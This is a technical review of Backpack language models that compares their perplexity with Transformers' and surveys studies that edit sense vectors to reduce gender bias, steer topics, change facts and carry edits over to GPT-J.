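LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. The Backpack did better on LAMBADA and clearly worse on BLiMP, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also took about 1.4 times as long to run, and Backpacks needed more training steps to converge.

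The results at three model sizes give some reason for caution about larger Backpacks. The Backpack's lead in perplexity on OpenWebText shrank from 2.9 points at the smallest size to 1.0 at the middle size and 0.1 at the largest, while its deficit on BLiMP grew from 2.2 points to 4.2 and then 5.6. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks will remain competitive at larger scales.

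A Backpack needs more than one sense per word. In shorter training runs with the middle-sized model, perplexity was 38.5 with one sense, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.0 with 64. Going from one sense to four added only 1.3 million parameters to a model of 74 million, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the improvement.

### A comparison at equal size

The 2023 results show the effect of adding sense vectors to a Transformer. If the total number of parameters is fixed, the added parameters could instead be used to make the Transformer larger. Skianis and colleagues compared a Backpack with a Transformer at about 70 million parameters, training both on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The Backpack did much worse, with a perplexity of 24.60 against the Transformer's 21.09.

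They then let the weights be negative. Their differential Backpack computes two sets of weights for each sense, in the same way as before, and subtracts one from the other:

$$A_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}_1 - \lambda_\ell\, \mathrm{softmax}_2$$

The model learns a number $\lambda_\ell$ for each sense that sets the strength of the subtraction. The logits are still a weighted sum, so every contribution is still exact, but some contributions now lower a word's logit. Perplexity fell to 23.52, closing 31 percent of the gap to the Transformer.

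The *bank* example shows why negative weights can help. With ordinary weights, the model can at most ignore the river sense. Lowering that sense's weight from 0.2 to 0 raises the probability of *loan* from 77 to 83 percent. A weight of −0.5 would subtract 1 from the logit of *river* and raise the probability of *loan* to 93 percent. An ordinary Transformer gains little from negative weights, because its later layers can already subtract. When Skianis and colleagues put the same mechanism into the attention layers of a plain Transformer, perplexity hardly changed (21.00 against 21.09).

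Their trained models did something similar with the real word *bank*. When the context changed from rivers to finance, the weight of the word's river sense fell from −0.10 to −0.50 in the differential Backpack, but only from 0.07 to 0.06 in the ordinary one. But cancelling wrong meanings is probably not the main use of negative weights. Setting them all to zero in the trained model raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, and predictions worsened slightly more after words with a single dictionary meaning than after words with eight or more.

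Cog Attention, another published rule that allows negative weights, reached only 24.72, no better than the ordinary Backpack, so negative weights are not enough by themselves either. Adding the two sets of weights instead of subtracting them gave 28 percent of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore depends on subtraction and on the particular way the differential Backpack does it.

### Lost depth or the linear readout

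Even the differential Backpack is 2.43 points behind the Transformer. The linear readout may be one reason. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of models designed to be interpretable, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn that adding up fixed vectors may limit a model when word senses interact in more complicated ways. Hewitt and colleagues had responded to a similar concern about negation by saying that a Transformer that recognizes a negation can shift the weights accordingly, but they left open whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers.

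Skianis and colleagues tested this by putting a small non-linear network between the weighted sum and the logits. Perplexity improved by only 0.43, or 18 percent of the remaining gap, but the calculated contributions of the most important senses were now typically wrong by more than 40 percent.

They attribute most of the remaining gap to depth. The sense network uses up parameters, so their Backpack has only eight Transformer layers, while the Transformer of equal size has 14. A plain Transformer with eight layers and 51 million parameters reached 23.38, only 0.14 better than the differential Backpack. On this account, storing separate vectors for every word limits the model's depth, and they suggest sharing one set of vectors across the whole vocabulary instead.

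The argument is convincing for the differential Backpack, though it also means that about 19 million extra parameters did not improve perplexity. It is less convincing for the ordinary Backpack, which was 1.22 points behind the eight-layer Transformer. In 2023, the largest Backpack had matched a Transformer as deep as the one inside it. Shorter training may be part of the reason for the difference, since Backpacks converge slowly and the 2026 models were trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the 2023 models.

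The gap remains with more training and a larger model. At 350 million parameters, after 13 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the Transformer reached 18.02, the ordinary Backpack 20.48 and the differential one 19.96. Negative weights closed 21 percent of the gap, down from 31 percent. Each result comes from a single training run. The differential version trains 12 to 16 percent more slowly than the ordinary one.

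### Other languages and existing models

All these experiments were in English, where one vocabulary item is often a whole word. Most Chinese words consist of several characters, and Sun and Hewitt trained a Chinese Backpack whose vocabulary items were single characters. It had 134 million parameters and a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a Transformer with 104 million parameters, and its training was less stable.

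The model appears to build word meanings by combining the senses of the characters in fairly constant proportions. For compound words, each character's share of a sense stayed within 20 percent of its average in about 96 percent of cases. Loanwords are harder because their characters stand only for sounds, with no meaning to inspect or change. Idioms are also difficult to interpret character by character.

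In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. They trained it on pairs of translated sentences so that both sentences in a pair produced similar mixtures of senses. The adapted models did about as well as models trained from scratch on two to four times as much text in the target language.

That standard is easy to meet, since the tests were multiple-choice and most of the models compared, including the adapted ones, scored only slightly above chance. The method also worked poorly for Chinese when the model kept its English vocabulary. Cruz and colleagues trained Backpacks around Transformers of up to 762 million parameters and found that larger Backpacks adapted better, but did not compare them with plain Transformers of equal size.

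Having to train a Backpack from scratch is an obstacle, because nearly all strong language models are ordinary Transformers. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried to convert a Transformer with 360 million parameters into a Backpack. Its perplexity on English test sentences rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357 in their main attempts. Even when they left the original network unchanged and trained only the new parts, perplexity was 237.

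They had more success leaving the original prediction in place and adding senses beside it. If $B$ is the Transformer's final vector and $M$ is a weighted sum of sense vectors, their model computes its logits from

$$H = B + gM$$

where *g* is a single learned number that starts at zero. Perplexity stayed at 25.09, and the same training recipe worked on two other families of models.

But we can now account exactly only for $gM$, and everything in $B$ is as opaque as before. By the measure that Cruz and Aji report, the sense path contributes about 1.7 percent. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share was about 1.5 percent, and the senses matched human judgements of word similarity less well than in the smaller model. Cruz and Aji suspect that a stronger model needs the added path less, so training does little to make it use the senses.

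## Editing a model through its sense vectors

The linear readout lets people work out what an edit will do to the logits before they make it. Suppose someone adds a vector *d* to sense $\ell$ of a word *x* and leaves everything else alone. The logit of any candidate word *w* then changes by

$$\Big(\sum_{j:\, x_j = x} \alpha_{\ell ij}\Big)\,(e_w \cdot d)$$

The second factor is the same in every text. Context affects only the first, which is the total weight on that sense wherever *x* has occurred so far. If the edit lowers the sense's score for *he* by 2, the logit of *he* falls by 1 where the weight is 0.5 and by 0.2 where it is 0.1. It never rises, because the weights can't be negative. (In the differential Backpack they can be, so there the same edit may push in opposite directions in two different texts.)

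The edit may still have unwanted effects. A sense vector contributes to the score of every word in the vocabulary, so deleting it to remove one association removes its others too. The Transformer may also give the sense weight in sentences where the association is correct, and the edit affects predictions there as well. If other senses of the word carry the same association, the edit removes only part of it.

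### Turning down a gendered sense

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns in their trained model encodes a gender stereotype. For *nurse*, it raises the score of *She* and lowers the scores of *he*, *his* and *himself*. For *developer*, it lowers the scores of *she* and *herself*, but also of *corruption* and *HR*.

They tested the effect of removing this sense on 40 profession nouns, using 13 short prompts such as *My CEO said that*, which a pronoun could follow. For each prompt they divided the larger of the two pronoun probabilities by the smaller, and then averaged:

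$$\text{bias ratio} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\frac{p(\textit{he})}{p(\textit{she})}, \frac{p(\textit{she})}{p(\textit{he})}\right)\right]$$

The ratio is 3 if *he* has a probability of 30 percent and *she* 10 percent, or the reverse, so a bias towards *he* for one profession can't cancel a bias towards *she* for another. A model with no bias would score 1.

| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Reported reduction |
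|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, tuned removal | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, tuned removal | 2.16 | 65% |

For tuned removal, they used a separate set of prompts to learn how much to remove for each noun. The reported percentages are reductions in the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. Removing sense 10 gives (4.34 − 2.88) / (4.34 − 1), or 44 percent. As a share of the whole ratio, the reduction is 34 percent for removing sense 10 and 50 percent for tuned removal.

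The Transformer result is a weak comparison. Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the embedding of *she* from that of *he* to get a "gender direction", then removed this direction from the embedding of each profession noun. They adapted this from a 2016 method for fixed word vectors, and a Transformer's later layers can probably recover the stereotype from what remains. The Backpack was also much less biased to begin with, and they have no strong hypothesis about why. They call the setting limited, since each prompt contains one profession and the test measures only the next pronoun. They note that the edit made *they* slightly more likely and plot its effect on the most likely next words after one phrase, *when the nurse walked into the room*, but they report no measure of side effects across all the prompts.

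In Chinese, Sun and Hewitt had to edit single characters, because most names of professions are compounds. Removing sense 15 from the character for *arms* cut the bias ratio of *soldier* from 58.13 to 21.34, but a similar edit lowered the ratio for *teacher* only from 4.69 to 3.65. Finding the right sense was harder than in English. Sense 3 had the largest difference between its scores for *he* and *she*, but reducing it helped only with *police*. Surprisingly, removing sense 15 from both characters of a compound worked less well than removing it from one. Sun and Hewitt suspect that their model spreads information about gender over several senses.

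### Measuring the side effects

An edit can always reduce bias by damaging the model, so Skianis and colleagues measured damage as well. For each of 20 profession nouns, they calculated which sense most strongly favoured one pronoun over the other. They then halved that sense's weights, removed them, or "suppressed" the sense by making all its weights negative. They measured damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is zero if the relative probabilities of all the non-gendered words stay the same.

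Their bias measure is the average absolute difference between the logarithms of the two pronoun probabilities, so zero means no bias. It can't be compared directly with the 2023 ratio, because logarithms reduce the influence of extreme cases. For two prompts with ratios of 1 and 9, the 2023 measure gives 5, while the average log difference is 1.10, which corresponds to a ratio of 3. The table shows the results of suppression.

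| Size and design | Bias before | Bias after | Side effects (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, ordinary Backpack | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.030 |
| 70M, differential Backpack | 1.77 | 1.47 | 0.095 |
| 170M, ordinary Backpack | 1.74 | 1.19 | 0.173 |
| 170M, differential Backpack | 1.92 | 1.16 | 0.056 |
| 350M, ordinary Backpack | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.233 |
| 350M, differential Backpack | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.042 |

At 170 million parameters, suppression reduced bias by 39.7 percent in the differential Backpack and 31.4 percent in the ordinary one, and its side effects were about a third as large in the differential model. But the differential model started with more bias, so the two ended at almost the same level. At 350 million parameters, the differential model ended slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

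Suppression is also an unfair test of the ordinary Backpack, which never had negative weights in training. At 170 million parameters, removing the sense instead lowered the ordinary Backpack's bias to 1.20 with side effects of 0.052, nearly as good as the differential model's 1.16 and 0.056. At 70 million parameters, the ordinary Backpack did better on every measure. Skianis and colleagues can't explain the reversal, and they trained only one model of each kind and size for this test.

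### Search results

Afzali, Velae and colleagues applied the same idea to a search engine in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025). They trained the 170-million-parameter Backpack to score how relevant a passage is to a query. Then they looked for the senses in which the vectors for pairs such as *he* and *she* are closest to opposite, and halved the two most gender-sensitive senses for every word in the vocabulary.

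They tested for bias on 1,765 queries that don't mention gender by comparing how often words like *she* and words like *he* occur in the top passages. Halving the two senses lowered this measure from 0.064 to 0.053 for the top ten results. Search quality fell slightly, from 0.334 to 0.325 on a scale where 1 means a relevant passage always comes first. A GPT-2 ranker of similar size scored 0.316.

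The edit took little work, but it removed only about a sixth of the measured bias. Afzali and colleagues don't report the effect of halving two other senses, which would show how much of the change is due to gender. Their ranker also passes the weighted sum through a small non-linear network, so nobody can calculate a sense's exact contribution to the relevance score.

### Steering towards a topic

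Strengthening senses can change what a model writes about. Hewitt and colleagues described each of 17 topics with a few words, such as *arts* and *culture*, and ranked every sense in the vocabulary by how strongly it predicts those words. At the strongest setting, they multiplied the top fifth of senses by 3.3 and the next fifth by 3. Each sense's multiplier shrinks back towards 1 as the words it predicts appear in the text.

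They compared this with PPLM, a method for ordinary Transformers that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues presented in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). PPLM uses a list of topic words or a small classifier to calculate how the model's internal vectors should change to make the topic more likely, and applies that change during generation. It is considerably slower than reweighting senses.

In the table, accuracy is the percentage of generated texts that a separate classifier assigned to the intended topic. MAUVE measures how closely the texts resemble human writing overall, with 1 as the best score.

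| Model and setting | Topic accuracy | MAUVE | Topic words, share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no control | 6.8% | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| PPLM, moderate | 23.9% | 0.81 | 2.6% |
| PPLM, strong | 37.7% | 0.41 | 12.3% |
| PPLM, strongest | 40.8% | 0.25 | 18.8% |
| Backpack, no control | 7.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% |
| Backpack, moderate | 24.3% | 0.90 | 1.5% |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3% | 0.83 | 3.5% |

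PPLM reached the highest accuracy, but at that point almost a fifth of its text consisted of the topic words. At similar accuracy, the Backpack's text was better, and the difference grew with stronger control. This is probably the most convincing of the 2023 demonstrations because it shows both the benefit and the damage. Even at its strongest setting, the Backpack missed the topic in nearly two thirds of texts.

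Sun and Hewitt used reweighting to bring out part of a word's meaning. The Chinese word for *beach* combines a character for *sand* with one for *shore*. Amplifying the *sand* character made the character for *particle* 1.74 times as likely to come next and *sea* 0.62 times as likely, while amplifying the *shore* character made *bask* 1.48 times as likely.

### From Apple to HP

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to change a fact. They edited every sense of *MacBook* so that it would predict *HP* wherever it had predicted *Apple*. Write $e_r$ for the embedding of the word to remove and $e_a$ for the one to add. The formula in the paper is

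$$\tilde{C}(x)_\ell = C(x)_\ell + \frac{C(x)_\ell \cdot e_r}{\lVert C(x_r)_\ell \rVert^2}\left(\frac{e_a}{\phi} - e_r\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\lVert e_a \rVert^2}{\lVert e_r \rVert^2}$$

The product $C(x)_\ell \cdot e_r$ is the sense's score for *Apple*, so senses unrelated to *Apple* hardly change. The edit is meant to subtract that score from *Apple* and add it to *HP*, with $\phi$ correcting for the different lengths of the two embeddings. If the embeddings don't overlap, a sense that gave *Apple* a score of 5 should now give it 0 and score *HP* 5 higher than before. This is exact only if the divisor is $\lVert e_r \rVert^2$. The printed formula instead divides by the squared length of Apple's own sense vector, which gives the same result only if the two lengths match.

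The evidence consists of a few samples. In one, the edited model continues a sentence about the MacBook with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". A similar edit made the model associate the quarterback Tom Brady with the Colts instead of the Patriots. Hewitt and colleagues call this a proof of concept and don't report how often the edit worked or what else it changed. The edit also works in only one direction. A text that mentions HP but not the MacBook contains none of the edited senses, so the model's predictions there don't change.

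### Learning from one simple example

In all these experiments, people chose the senses by hand or with a rule made for one purpose. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) automates the choice and tests it much more strictly. In six kinds of task, Hewitt and colleagues give the model one simple example of each behaviour they want to change, then test it on more complicated texts. For instance, the model learns from a plain statement of Romania's capital and is tested on a paragraph about Romanian culture that leads up to the city's name.

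| Task | Simple example | Success on a test text |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | *The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis* | Capital gets at least 20% probability |
| Chief executives | *The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo* | Name gets at least 5% |
| Stereotypes | *An aspect of researchers is coldhearted* (to unlearn) | Stereotype gets less than 0.1% |
| Pronouns | *The nurse said*, then *he* or *she* | Probabilities within a factor of 1.5 |
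| Verb forms | *The pilots screen incoming flight data* | Correct form at least 16 times as likely |
| Recent subjects | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | Related name gets at least 5% |

The edited model must also predict ordinary web text almost as well as before. Hewitt and colleagues capped the increase in its average loss at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent. Under the strictest cap, a perplexity of 20 could rise only to about 20.0006.

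Their method, sense finetuning, first scores each of the Backpack's 804,112 sense vectors for importance to an example:

$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_{t} \alpha_{tc} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The first sum is the weight on sense *c* when the model predicts the answer (or both answers, for a pair such as *he* and *she*). The second term is the sense's average weight in ordinary text, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$, usually 1,000. The rule therefore favours senses that have high weight in the example and low weight elsewhere. It selects about ten senses per example, and training changes only those. With 119 capitals to learn, training can still change about a thousand vectors.

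When the aim is to make an answer *y* more likely, a training step moves each chosen sense in the direction

$$\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big(e_{y_t} - \sum_w p(w)\, e_w\Big)$$

Training moves the selected sense vectors towards the embedding of the correct answer and away from the average of what the model currently predicts. For Nauru, whose capital is Yaren, the rule selected senses of the word fragment *aur*, and training raised their scores for the pieces of *Yaren*. The penalty on senses common in ordinary text is important here because the fragment can also be part of other words.

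### Results and overgeneralization

Hewitt and colleagues compared sense finetuning with two standard methods. Full finetuning adjusts every parameter, and LoRA trains small additions to some of the model's weight matrices. The table gives the gain in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the six tasks. The GPT-J rows are for GPT-J-6B, the much larger Transformer.

| Model and cap on added loss | Full finetuning | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
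|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Backpack, 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Backpack, 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J, 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-J, 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-J, 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

On the Backpack, sense finetuning has the highest average under every cap, and its relative advantage is greatest under the strictest cap. The 4.8-point gain is from an initial success rate of 29.6 percent, and nearly four fifths of it comes from two tasks, pronouns (12.0 points) and verb forms (10.6). For capitals, sense finetuning gained 2.6 points and full finetuning gained 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Sense vectors seem better suited to adjusting a preference between words than to adding facts.

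To test whether an edit spreads too far, Hewitt and colleagues wrote texts where it should not apply. For example, after learning that Tokyo is Japan's capital, the model should still predict *Kyoto* in a sentence about Kyoto's temples. Under the strictest cap, sense finetuning did almost no harm on these texts. Under the loosest, it raised the average loss on them from 24.8 to 27.0, mostly on the stereotype and verb tasks, while full finetuning did no harm on average. Sense finetuning's larger gains under the loosest cap therefore come with some overgeneralizing.

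MEMIT, an editing method made for Transformers, worked much better when the researchers marked the subject of each edit. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, under the middle cap, it gained 2.7 points on capitals from plain text and 21.0 when the words naming the country were also marked. Marking the subject raised its gain on pronouns from 7.3 points to 32.2. Pythia is a different and much larger model than the Backpack, so these results don't show which method is better, but someone who can mark the subject of each edit may not need a Backpack.

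### Carrying edits over to other models

GPT-J has no sense vectors of its own. To edit it, Hewitt and colleagues edited the small Backpack and added the resulting change to GPT-J's predictions:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\left(\log p_{\text{edited}} - \log p_{\text{original}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The last two probabilities come from the Backpack, first after the edit and then before it. The strength $\beta$ is as close to 1 as the cap allows, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. GPT-J doesn't change. The two models must split text into the same tokens, and the Backpack must run alongside GPT-J. Running both the edited and unedited Backpack takes little more computation than running one, because the edit leaves the contextualization weights unchanged.

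Under the strictest cap, this gained 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the better of the two methods that edit GPT-J directly. Under the looser caps, direct editing did better. The strict-cap result may also overstate the Backpack's advantage, because finetuning is very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate when so little damage is allowed, and the researchers tried only ten combinations of settings for each direct method.

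Cruz and Aji added sense vectors alongside a Transformer's own prediction, then edited them. In each of 5,161 cases where people had suggested substitutes for a word in a sentence, they strengthened one of the word's senses by 20 percent. When they chose the sense using the model's own predictions, the substitutes became more likely in 89.8 percent of cases, compared with about half when they chose a sense at random. But the increase was tiny, about 0.1 percent of the substitutes' original probability.

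Cruz and Aji also compared changing the best sense for each case with changing the best single number in the Transformer's final vector. Changing the number had 6.2 times the effect of changing the sense but 31 times the side effects, and they conclude that senses allow more precise control. The figures don't support this, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are this small, so a sense edit 6.2 times as strong should have about 38 times the side effects.
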